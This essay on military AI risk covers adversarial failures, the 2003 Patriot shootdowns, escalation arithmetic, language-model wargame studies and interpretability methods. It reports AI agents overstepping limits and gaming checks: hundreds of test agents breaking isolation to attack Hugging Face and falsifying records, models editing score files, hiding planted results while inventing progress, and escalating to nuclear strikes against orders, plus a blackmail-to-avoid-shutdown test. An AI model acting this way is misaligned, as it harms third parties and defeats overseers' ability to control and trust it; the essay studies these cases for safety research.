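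Drivers and pedestrians also seldom try to make a car's software fail, whereas an enemy has good reason to. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), the defence analyst Paul Scharre recounts a test in which engineers spent six days training a robot's software to detect US Marines. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach the robot undetected, and all succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one disguised himself as a fir tree. The story comes from a former official, not a published report, but it is plausible because the software had learned what walking Marines look like.

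An enemy can also turn a rare failure into a common one. Suppose the patrol drone misses vehicles under one unusual pattern of netting. In trials, it missed only 1% of vehicles this way because the netting was rare. Once the enemy discovers the pattern and puts it on every vehicle, the drone detects none of them.

Speed leaves people less time to notice problems. UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) expects many autonomous weapons to be tightly coupled, meaning that trouble in one part immediately affects the next. Two opposing systems might even provoke each other before anyone could step in. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) adds that failures in real use are harder to detect when people trust the outputs too much.

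### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Some of the best-documented surprises in war came from software that used rules written by engineers rather than machine learning. During the invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence missiles shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The rules in Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

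The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) reconstructs the Tornado's loss. The Patriot's rules for identifying anti-radiation missiles were very broad, because they covered the many types available around the world, not just those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's flight path matched these rules when the aircraft began to descend towards its base in Kuwait. Its transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, did not respond, most likely because of a power failure that the cockpit didn't display. The Patriot battery also lacked the codes for a second method of identification.

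The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew couldn't see the wider picture of the airspace. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

The US and British accounts differ in emphasis. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command blamed the transponder failure for the misidentification and found that the crew had followed procedure. The British board listed eight contributory factors, including the procedures themselves.

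The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, pointed to a mismatch between Patriot and the war. Patriot operated largely automatically, which suits a heavy missile attack, but in 30 days it engaged only nine enemy ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. This is the same problem as distribution shift, although Patriot was not a trained system.

Patriots shot down an aircraft in only about one of every 20,000 sorties. But US Patriot units carried out just 11 engagements in the campaign, and two of them (18%) were against friendly aircraft, a rate the US Army considered unacceptable. When friendly aircraft outnumber enemy missiles by thousands to one, a system can classify nearly everything correctly and still be wrong in a large share of the cases where it fires.

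Some people should not have been surprised. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a US Army Research Laboratory review (Hawley, 2007), found that operational tests had already shown that Patriot's software could misclassify aircraft and missiles. Either nobody told the users, or the users did little about it. The Defense Science Board also noted that the transponder system had performed poorly in many training exercises.

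Investigators later understood much of what had gone wrong, although the Board cautioned that they often had too little data to establish the exact causes. The case also counts against Holland Michel's suggestion that unforeseeable failures are unique to autonomous systems. Anyone with access could have read Patriot's rules and still not known that a transponder would lose power that night or that a crate of radios would arrive late.

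### Drone boats and drones without a link

The evidence on newer systems is thinner. In August 2025, Reuters reported two accidents during US Navy tests of autonomous, uncrewed boats. In one, off California, a boat stalled and another hit its side and vaulted over its deck. A few weeks earlier, a boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat towing it, throwing the captain into the sea. A person familiar with the tests blamed software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and separate autonomy software. If that is right, the accidents had more to do with how the programs were connected than with anything a network had learned.

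If the investigators' inference is correct, the Zaporizhzhia drone used trained software to recognise targets. But it is unclear what would have surprised its developers, since they may have wanted it to fly at a propane tank. Nobody has publicly established whether the recognition software, the steering or the wind made it miss.

Even less is known about the ten Ukrainian drones near Bakhmut. Their developer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, has reported that they identified and attacked soldiers after losing their communications link, as he had intended. We can't call a decision unforeseen without knowing what someone had predicted, and we don't know that for either Ukrainian case. Neither case involved learning in the field.

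### Agents that exceeded their authority in 2026

The best evidence about more advanced agents comes from AI companies. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on cybersecurity tasks, some of which were impossible by mistake. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them then took part in an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They acknowledged in their written reasoning that this was outside their assigned tasks, but went ahead.

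OpenAI first said that the agents attacked Hugging Face to steal the test's solutions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Three outside researchers then examined the records, two from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research. According to their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), the agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. They already had a way to produce correct answers, but they expected the scorer to also check how they had obtained them.

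The agents were apparently wrong about the check, which OpenAI had not implemented. Someone who knew that the agents were pursuing a high score could still have failed to predict the attack, because it also depended on this false belief.

Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that she had expected a few agents that had each escaped separately and were trying to steal answers. She had not expected that agents would form large teams, risk failing their own tasks to help the others, or try to falsify the records of what they had done. Even so, within weeks she and her colleagues could explain fairly coherently why the agents behaved as they did.

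The fact that the agents cheated was less surprising. Cotra notes that developers had already seen single agents cheat by editing the tests they had to pass, and The Decoder mentions similar incidents at Anthropic and dozens more that METR had documented across the major AI companies. People could have predicted that agents with impossible tasks would cheat, but not that hundreds of them would attack another company together. Testing each agent alone would not have revealed the joint attack. Later agents learned techniques from earlier agents' messages, so the group's behaviour changed without any retraining.

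The explanation has weaknesses. The investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and had to leave much of the analysis to often unreliable AI agents. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) points out that they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have caught them. About 7% of the transcripts contained small falsifications by the agents themselves. The investigators also inferred motives partly from the agents' written reasoning, which may not include everything that caused their actions. Knowing that the agents were trying to fool a scorer also doesn't explain how their training produced that goal, which METR wants companies to investigate.

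The incident shows that a capable agent can acknowledge a limit in writing and still exceed it. It doesn't show how often military agents would exceed their orders, because these agents were working on a scored test and none of them controlled a weapon.

### Whether better engineering would prevent the surprises

Many of these failures look like ordinary engineering problems. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, treats brittleness, opacity and vulnerability to attack as design problems that operators can't be expected to solve. It proposes certifying systems before the military awards a contract. A standard document would record each system's tests, representative training data, appropriate uses and known failure modes.

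The Tornado case supports this view. Tighter rules for identifying missiles would have removed one of its causes, and the British also recommended a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure and an identification check after take-off. None of these required a new theory of how machines decide. The patrol drone's trouble with glare could be reduced by adding training pictures taken in low sun. But a certificate can list only the failures that someone has found, and even known failures may go unfixed. Patriot's testers had already found that it misclassified targets, but this led to neither a software fix nor a change in crew training.

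Testing also takes a very large number of trials when failures are rare. If a system passes *n* independent trials without a failure, statisticians can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below one in a million therefore takes about three million trials without a failure, under conditions like those of actual use. The Defense Science Board estimated that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times during the invasion, so even an error rate of one in a million could have produced several misclassifications. If engineers retrain a network to fix one fault, the earlier trials are weaker evidence about the new version.

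UNIDIR makes a more general objection based on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory that accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly coupled systems. It cites Chernobyl and the loss of two space shuttles, which happened despite safeguards and careful planning. But accidents can be inevitable and still be very rare. Airliners are complex too, and flying became much safer as investigators studied crashes and shared their findings. Armies could do much the same after accidents in their own tests. This will be harder in combat, where wreckage may lie behind enemy lines and publishing a weakness may help the enemy.

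Better engineering might also have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. If OpenAI had properly isolated its agents from one another and from the internet, they could not have carried it out, whatever their goals. Military agents like those in the Pentagon's Agent Network are harder to isolate because they need access to intelligence and operational systems to do their work.

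## Simulated crises and the risk of escalation

One drone that attacks the wrong target can kill several people, as happened in Zaporizhzhia, but it can't start a war by itself. A mistake becomes a catastrophe only if other machines or people respond to it, and it's possible that nobody has tested how they will respond to one another.

### Two tested systems with an untested result

In April 2011, the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two sellers on Amazon were each asking more than a million dollars for a textbook about flies. One seller's software set its price once a day at 0.9983 times the other's, to be slightly cheaper. The other seller's software set its price at 1.2706 times the first seller's, probably because that seller had no copy and would have to buy one to fill an order. Either rule would have worked well against a competitor with a steady price, but together they raised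 both prices by about 27% a day, and the more expensive copy reached $23.7 million before anyone stepped in.

Anyone who had seen both sellers' rules could have predicted the result with simple arithmetic, but each seller knew only one of them. Prediction is harder for armies because they deliberately hide their systems' rules from each other. Engineers can test a border-defence system against a simulated enemy, but they have to guess how the enemy's own automated system will react. If both systems answer any move with slightly more force than they detect, each will appear restrained in tests against an opponent that doesn't escalate, but they will escalate when they face each other.

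Speed makes this much harder to correct. A quantity that grows 27% a round increases a thousandfold in about 29 rounds. The booksellers' software took a day for each round, so the sellers had a month to notice. Two weapon systems that each respond within a second would finish 29 rounds in about a minute, roughly how long the Patriot crew had to judge a single aircraft.

### Errors that happen together

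Suppose the automated sensors of two hostile forces meet 50 times a day, and each encounter has a 1-in-1,000 chance of a false alarm, in which a system reports an attack that isn't happening. In 100 days there are 5,000 encounters. If the false alarms are independent of one another, the chance of at least one is:

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%

The average number of false alarms is five, so a system that is right 99.9% of the time will almost certainly raise one within a few months.

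The result is different if all the sensors run the same software, because one unusual condition can cause them all to make the same mistake. Suppose that on one day in a thousand, a pattern of haze makes every encounter look like an attack, and that false alarms never happen otherwise. Each encounter still has a 1-in-1,000 chance of a false alarm, but the chance of any false alarm in 100 days falls to 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. On a day with that haze, however, headquarters receives 50 reports of an attack. An officer might dismiss one stray report, but 50 reports from different places seem to confirm one another, so shared software can make false alarms more dangerous even though they occur on fewer days.

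If opposing armies build their advisory systems on the same commercial language model, the systems could also share its errors. A model that overrates threats would alarm both sides at once, though one that underrates them might calm both.

### From a false alarm to a war

Most false alarms do not escalate. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the alarm. Even a deadly error does not always escalate. In 1988, the crew of an American cruiser mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board, but the United States and Iran did not go to war over it.

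For a false alarm to become a war, someone or something has to fire because of it, the other side has to fire back, the fighting has to spread beyond the units involved, and leaders have to fail to stop it. Suppose each of these four steps has a 1-in-10 chance of following from the one before. With an average of five false alarms in 100 days, the chance of war in that time is about:

5 × 0.1⁴ = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000

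If both armies let their systems fire and return fire automatically, the first two steps always happen, and the chance becomes:

5 × 0.1² = 0.05, or 1 in 20

These probabilities are invented, and all of them would be higher during a crisis. But in this example, halving the false alarm rate would halve the chance of war, while automating those two decisions would multiply it by 100, so the risk depends on more than sensor accuracy.

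### The first simulations

There are no records of wars started by AI, so researchers have tested language models as leaders of imaginary countries. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, play military or foreign-policy leaders in simulations that included invasions and cyberattacks. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five models escalated significantly at the start. Peaceful actions were more common than escalation, but most of the models occasionally chose a violent or nuclear action. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) describes these escalations as sudden and without a reliable pattern. A forecaster could therefore have predicted that some runs would escalate suddenly, but not which ones.

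Max Lamparth and colleagues compared AI models with 214 national-security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and experts broadly agreed, but the models' responses could be more aggressive and shifted when the researchers changed the scenario.

Aryan Shrivastava and colleagues studied inconsistency by asking five models for written advice in a military crisis. The same model could give quite different advice when asked the same question again. For most of the models, rewording the question without changing its meaning affected the advice more than the randomness in how the model chooses its words. Even if engineers turned that randomness off, two staff officers who phrased the same briefing differently might still receive different plans.

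Companies have long since replaced the models in all three studies. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes a 2025 study that reported similar problems in 12 newer models, including nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. The study also found that better reasoning did not reduce the risk.

### Strikes on civilians

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* reports 90 simulated air conflicts, 30 each with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. In each one, copies of a single model controlled six imaginary countries. Every country chose three actions from a list of 30 on each of 14 turns. Countries attacked purely civilian targets, such as hospitals and refugee camps, in about two-thirds of the Llama runs, about a third of the GPT-4o runs and about a sixth of the Gemini runs.

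Llama's runs contained an average of 3.47 attacks on civilians, GPT-4o's 1.50 and Gemini's 0.90. Among only the runs with at least one such attack, the averages were about 5.2, 4.5 and 5.4. The models therefore seem to differ mainly in how often a run includes any attack on civilians, though Gemini's last figure comes from only about five runs. Perhaps the averages for these runs are similar because copies of a model answer each other's attacks in kind, but the study didn't test this.

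The harm also grew as the conflicts went on. The study gave each civilian or dual-use target an expected number of deaths based on past strikes, such as 5 for a bridge and 210 for a hospital. The average expected deaths per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. Someone who had run the tests to the end could expect this rise in the next conflict, but not if they had stopped every test after four turns.

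The rates themselves are weak evidence about real wars. Half of the 30 available actions were military strikes, which the study acknowledges may have encouraged aggression.

### Nuclear crises between models

In another experiment, described in *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 two-player games. Each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next action, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Neither saw the other's action until both had chosen. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne assigned them numbers up to 1,000 for his analysis, but the models saw only verbal descriptions.

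In 95% of the games, at least one side passed the level at which countries use nuclear weapons on the battlefield. Threats to destroy cities rank above that level, so a few of these games may have involved no actual strike. Nuclear threats and strikes seldom made the opponent back down. The other side de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 actions at the nuclear level. Players sometimes reduced their level of violence, but they never chose any of the eight options for making concessions.

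The rules probably contributed to that last result, so its strong consistency is not clear evidence of a foreseeable tendency in the models. Each turn, the side that escalated further gained ground, and a side that gained enough ground won. A player trying to win had little reason to concede anything.

GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most between scenarios. In games without a deadline, it typically peaked at only 175, which meant moving nuclear weapons forward, and it lost all four it played against other models. In the eight games with a deadline, it typically peaked at 900, between threatening to destroy cities and giving a final warning before doing so, and it won six. Someone who had watched only the games without a deadline would have judged it safely restrained.

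The other models made the same mistake. In one game with a 20-turn limit, GPT-5.2 showed restraint for 18 turns. On turn 19, Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2 would keep to conventional weapons, but GPT-5.2 chose a series of nuclear strikes. Gemini had a long record of GPT-5.2's behavior, but the approaching deadline made that record a poor basis for prediction. In the games without a deadline, GPT-5.2's restraint was easier to predict, and opponents exploited it by escalating further.

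The deadlines may not explain the whole change, because the scenarios with deadlines also had higher stakes. In one, players were told that the enemy was about to launch a massive nuclear strike and that "success requires decisive nuclear action". Two of the tournament's three cases of full-scale nuclear war came from that scenario. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from the rest of the scenarios.

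Only one of those three cases was a deliberate choice, made by Gemini. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose an extreme action short of full-scale war, and a simulated accident turned it into full-scale war. Whenever a player took an action at the nuclear level, the game had a 5–15% chance of replacing it with one up to three steps higher, and only that player knew this was unintended. Players could have announced publicly that an escalation was an accident, but some instead reasoned that the accident was useful because it made them look reckless. An army that relied on such an adviser could lose one of the best chances of stopping a false alarm from spreading, which is to tell the other side quickly that it was a mistake.

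Each model also played one game against a copy of itself. Claude's game ended in 7 turns, after rapid nuclear escalation. GPT-5.2's game lasted all 40 turns, and neither side did more than announce that it was considering nuclear weapons. These are single games in different scenarios, but they fit the idea that giving both sides the same model can calm a crisis or inflame it.

### The same models in other tests

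Jensen and colleagues work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and at Scale AI, which is building planning software for the Pentagon. They asked eight models to advise a country in 151 expert-written nuclear-policy scenarios. In 76 of these, the models chose among five options: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, and using nuclear force. The researchers varied the country and the wording, and asked every question five times, reordering the options each time, which produced about 380,000 answers.

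Each model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers to the escalation questions, but recommended nuclear threats in 8% to 22%, depending on the model. All five answers to the same question agreed only 43% of the time. For 24% of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others.

The 43% rate of full agreement is less alarming than it sounds, because five answers can easily include one exception. If a model gave its most common answer 85% of the time on every question, all five answers would agree on about 44% of questions (0.85⁵), and at least four would agree on about 84%. In fact, at least four agreed on only 67%, so the disagreement must be concentrated in certain questions. The models answer some questions almost the same way every time and vary much more on others, and a tester can find out which by asking each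 question repeatedly.

An officer could use the same method. For DeepSeek, the least consistent model, 78% of the nuclear recommendations came on questions where it also recommended something non-nuclear at least once. Asking each question five times would expose many of these inconsistencies, but it wouldn't reveal bad advice that a model gives every time. Gemini was the most consistent of the eight models on the escalation questions, and it also recommended using nuclear weapons most often.

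On average, the models recommended a nuclear option 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this a bias, because countries have different nuclear policies and different advice may suit them. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike raised the rate by about 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and 4 each for GPT-5.2 and GLM, but had no significant effect on the other five models.

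A change of language can have a much larger effect. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models a single decision in a fictional conflict, with 30 runs for each combination of model, language and situation. Only the country the model advised had nuclear weapons. Touchent told the models that this country's leaders expected to win, that a launch would win the conflict immediately and that the enemy couldn't retaliate, and didn't mention civilians.

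When its side was already winning easily, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still launched in 40% of runs in English, but never in Japanese. In the same situation, Gemini 3.1 Pro launched in 53% of runs in English, 13% in Japanese, and 100% in French and Portuguese. When Touchent kept the question in English and told Claude Sonnet which language to reason in, it launched in 93% of runs with English reasoning and 37% with Japanese. Telling it to reason in English therefore raised the rate from 40% to 93%, even though it was presumably doing so already.

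For Claude Sonnet in English, a forecaster who knows the 40% launch rate can achieve a Brier score of 0.24 at best, which is barely better than always saying 50%. In Japanese, the model launched in none of 30 runs, so its decision was safer and easier to predict, although the true launch rate could still be as high as about 10%. Predictable models were not necessarily safe, however. GPT-5.2's decision was very easy to forecast because it launched in at least 93% of the runs in every language and every situation.

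GPT-5.2 recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers to Jensen and colleagues. In Payne's games, it went past the level of battlefield nuclear use 64% of the time, but never deliberately chose full-scale war. DeepSeek V3.2 also varied widely, from under 2% with Jensen and colleagues to at least 83% with Touchent. A tester who measured either model in one of these settings could forecast its behaviour there fairly well and still be completely wrong about the next setting. How often a model escalates depends so much on the situation, the rules and the wording that a single figure for the model means very little.

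It may be easier to predict whether a change in the prompt will make a model escalate more often than to predict how often it will escalate. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) simulated a dispute over Greenland with eight models, including the more recent GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. All eight escalated more often when the prompt primed them with coercion. Escalation included harsh rhetoric and economic pressure, so this is weak evidence about war, but a tester could reasonably expect the same priming to make the next model escalate more often too.

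### How much a game resembles a war

All of these scenarios are artificial, and nobody dies if a model makes a bad choice. Touchent presented the decision as a move in an academic game because several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. The launch rates therefore come from models playing a role. In a real crisis, some might refuse to help.

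Armies want to use AI models in wargames. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* describes Thunderforge, a Pentagon project meant to draft operation plans and test them in automated wargames. A model that treats nuclear weapons as a routine move in such a game could make a reckless plan look good before any commander sees it.

A list of options can also distort the results, because it may leave out what a model would otherwise recommend. Jensen and colleagues checked this by adding "None of the above" to a sample of questions. Models chose it in 12 of 64 answers about escalation. Across all topics, though, the alternatives they proposed mostly resembled a listed option, often with conditions attached.

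People escalate in wargames too. In Proud Prophet, a 1983 exercise, senior officials followed actual US war plans, and the game ended in a nuclear exchange that killed about half a billion people, according to Paul Bracken, a strategist who took part. Most of the newer studies have no human players for comparison, so they can't show that models are more dangerous than people. Lamparth and colleagues made that comparison, but with models that are now obsolete.

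Still, the officials in Proud Prophet knew they were playing a game, and real leaders have been far more cautious for eight decades. A language model receives text in both a game and a real crisis. It might become more cautious if it recognised a real crisis, or it might not recognise one, and no experiment has tested this. Payne suggests that people avoid nuclear war partly because they fear it, and that models may lack this fear.

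Newer models may behave differently from those in the experiments, and Jensen and colleagues limit their findings to the exact versions they tested. Possible differences between versions weaken both the evidence that AI is prone to escalate and any assurance that the next model an army adopts will be safe.

### What practitioners expect

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of more than 100 people who work in national security. Most of them put the risk of a catastrophe from advanced AI at or above the level they consider acceptable. They also preferred caution to speed in developing AI and would not prioritize general-purpose, highly autonomous systems.

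These answers concern advanced AI in general, including its use in intelligence and cyberattacks, so they aren't estimates of the chance that a false alarm will start a war. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, supported the survey. The respondents work in national security and know how their own institutions work, but they have no more experience of AI-driven wars than anyone else. They named speed of response as the largest gap in defences against AI threats, and agreed that the US government lacks a dedicated, independent capacity to test AI systems. They disagreed about whether a loss of control over AI would be visible in time to matter.

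## What interpretability research can and cannot show

People's ability to notice an AI system going wrong depends partly on whether they can examine its internal workings. Interpretability researchers dispute the first premise of the argument against military AI, which is that people can't do this. These researchers can sometimes identify what a network is responding to, then test their answer by altering the network's internal activity and observing how the output changes.

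Suppose the patrol drone's network really did learn to rely on the churned mud under the tanks in its training photographs, because nearly all the lorries stood on roads. Its rule amounts to this:

total = 3 × mud + 1 × tank shape

Mud and tank shape each count as 1 if present and 0 if absent, and the drone treats anything with a total above 2 as a military vehicle. A tank on mud gets 4 and a lorry on a road gets 0, but a lorry on mud gets 3, and the drone would fire at it. The engineers can't read this rule off the weights. (AI researchers have long told a similar story about an army network that learned to recognise cloudy weather instead of tanks, though nobody has traced it to a documented experiment.)

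### Marking the parts of a picture that matter

For images, an explanation method usually produces a heat map. An engineer can make one by covering each part of the photograph in turn with a grey patch and running the network again. Covering the tank lowers the total from 4 to 3, while covering the mud lowers it to 1, so the map is brightest over the mud. Faster methods calculate how much changing each pixel would change the total, much as an attacker does when designing a deceptive image.

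A heat map shows which parts of an image affect a network's output, but not which features the network is detecting there. If the map is bright around a tank's tracks, an engineer may conclude that the network has learned to detect tracks, when it may be detecting the mud around them. *Explainable AI in the military domain* (Wood, 2024) repeats an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who compared two heat maps of the same photograph of a dog. One showed the evidence for labelling the dog a Siberian husky and the other showed the evidence for labelling it a flute, and the two maps looked almost the same.

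Researchers have also tested these methods directly, with some poor results. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced networks' trained weights with random ones, which destroyed everything the networks had learned. Some methods still produced much the same maps. In 2022, Adebayo and another group planted false clues in training images and checked whether explanations would expose them. The explanations were ineffective when the user didn't already know what the clue was, especially if it was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Some maps also pointed to clues that the network wasn't using. An engineer who doesn't already suspect the mud may therefore learn nothing from a heat map.

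The maps may also get worse when a commander most needs them. Lindelauf and Meerveld (2025), in *Building Trust in Military AI Starts with Opening the Black Box*, write that explanations of object-detection networks depend heavily on the network's design, its training data and the setting, and often degrade when the data shift. They run the Dutch defence ministry's data-science centre and work on such systems, but they give no figures to support this claim.

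### Reading a concept with a probe

A probe is a small formula that reads one concept from a network's internal activity. To build one for tanks, an engineer runs a thousand photographs through the network, half of them with tanks, and records the activity of a middle layer as a list of numbers, *h*. She then looks for weights *p* that make this sum high when there is a tank and low when there isn't:

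p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + … + pₙhₙ

If the sum separates new photographs correctly 99% of the time, that layer contains information about tanks, but the engineer can't conclude that the network decides by looking for them. In this network, the tank's shape never changes the decision, because the total is at least 3 with mud and at most 1 without it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), a study by the AI company Anthropic, describes this as a general weakness of probes, which may recover information that a model holds but doesn't use.

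Each probe also detects only the concept someone chose to look for. A probe for mud would work well here, but nobody would build one unless they already suspected that mud mattered.

### Splitting activity into features

Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to find concepts that nobody chose in advance. A layer with a thousand units can represent many more than a thousand concepts, because each unit takes part in many of them. The autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild the layer's activity from a large set of patterns, *d*, called features, using only a few at a time:

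h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here *f* is the strength of each feature in a given photograph, and most of these strengths are zero. Training balances two aims, accurate rebuilding and few active features:

error = (distance between *h* and the rebuilt *h*)² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

A larger λ produces fewer active features but a less accurate copy. The engineer then looks at the photographs in which each feature is strongest. If the photographs for one feature show tanks, tractors and empty fields, all with churned mud, she has found that the feature responds to mud, without having suspected this beforehand.

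A sparse autoencoder's copy of a model's internal activity is incomplete, and the missing part can matter. In 2024, OpenAI researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's activity. When they replaced the original activity with the copy, GPT-4 performed like a model trained with roughly a tenth of the computing power. The features had therefore missed much of what GPT-4 gained from its training.

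The best-known negative result came in March 2025 from the Google DeepMind team led by Neel Nanda. The team tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests and found that detectors built from sparse-autoencoder features did worse than ordinary probes, particularly on requests unlike those in the training data. It then gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Nanda still calls them "useful and great but somewhat limited and flawed" in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of responses that Anthropic invited to its study. Probes can be better for detecting a known danger, while features are more useful to someone who doesn't yet know what to look for.

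### Tracing a circuit

Circuit tracing connects features in different layers to show how the network reached one output. For each pair, engineers multiply the earlier feature's strength by its effect on the later one. In the photograph of a tank on mud, the mud contributes 1 × 3 = 3 to the total and the tank's shape contributes 1 × 1 = 1. A real graph would also include earlier steps, perhaps linking brown texture and wheel ruts to mud, and mud to "military vehicle".

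Each graph describes one input, often not very well. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers estimated that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published were among the successes. If a quarter is typical, an inquiry that depended on tracing a particular decision would fail more often than it succeeded.

### Changing a feature to see what happens

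An engineer who thinks mud causes the label can test this by intervening. She runs the photograph of the tank through the network, subtracts the mud feature's pattern from the middle layer's activity and lets the calculation continue. The total falls from 4 to 1, and the label changes. If she subtracts the tank shape's pattern instead, the total falls only to 3 and the label stays the same. Adding mud to a photograph of a lorry on a road raises the total from 0 to 3. These results are much better evidence than a heat map or a probe, because she has changed the suspected cause and seen the effect.

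They are only as reliable as the pattern she subtracts. If the pattern captures only half of the mud's influence, the total falls from 4 to 2.5, which is still above 2, and she wrongly concludes that mud doesn't matter. Nanda warns of this problem and adds that making a stronger change to compensate also magnifies any errors in the pattern.

The engineer can photograph a tank on a road and test the network on the image. If the network fails to detect the tank, she knows something is wrong without needing a theory of how the network works internally. In that case, interpretability was useful mainly for helping her choose which photograph to take.

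### Concepts that a language model has not written down

Gurnee and colleagues developed a method for language models called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which translates internal activity into words. For each layer, the researchers calculated how a slight change in the activity would affect the model's final layer, at the same point in the text or later, and averaged the result over a thousand texts. Leaving out a rescaling step, the calculation is:

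J = average of ∂(final activity) / ∂(activity at this layer)

word scores = W × J × h

W is the part of the model that turns final activity into a score for each word. The words with the highest scores are the ones that the activity tends to make the model produce, even if it doesn't produce them this time.

For example, the researchers gave a model the words "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model answered 8, and the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the question nor the answer. When they replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, a swap produced the expected answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The researchers knew in advance which answer each swap should produce, so these figures also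 measure how well they could predict a swap's effect.

The words that the lens identifies never account for more than 10% of the variation in a layer's activity, but this small part has an unusually large effect. In another test, the researchers built a probe for the unspoken step in each of 90 questions and split it in two. Swapping the part made of J-lens patterns, typically 10–15% of the probe, redirected the answer in 61% of cases. Swapping the much larger remainder redirected it in 28%, and in only 6% when they also held the J-lens patterns fixed. The share of a network's activity that a method captures is therefore a poor measure of how much of the network's behaviour it explains.

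Some behaviour doesn't depend on these words. When Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage, the lens showed "Spanish". After the researchers swapped this for "French", the model said the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, so the word in the lens did not explain which language the model wrote in.

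Gurnee and colleagues can't say in advance which tasks will depend on concepts the lens can read. They think the lens might miss a bad habit if training had made it automatic enough. The lens also misses ideas with no single-word name, doesn't show how the words it lists relate to one another, and sometimes produces lists that nobody can interpret. It wouldn't help much with the drone's network, which produces a single score and so has no vocabulary to read.

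### What the lens found in tests of misbehaviour

The method is more promising for AI advisers. In one audit, Opus 4.5 searched for recent research, and the auditor returned fabricated results. The lens showed "fake", "fraud" and "injection" while the model read them. The model then left the results out of its answer, reported invented research progress instead and didn't tell the user that anything was wrong. An intelligence officer would want to know that an adviser had treated a report as planted. In another case, Opus 4.6 was supposed to improve a system's performance but instead edited the file that held the system's score. The lens showed "manipulation" as the model typed the false figures.

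Gurnee and colleagues also used interventions to investigate why a model behaved well. They gave Sonnet 4.5 a fictional scenario in which it could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an executive. It never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, and in 71% of them it wrote that the situation was a test. After the researchers removed the patterns for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario", the model mentioned a test in 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 (7%). Its good behaviour had depended partly on recognising the test.

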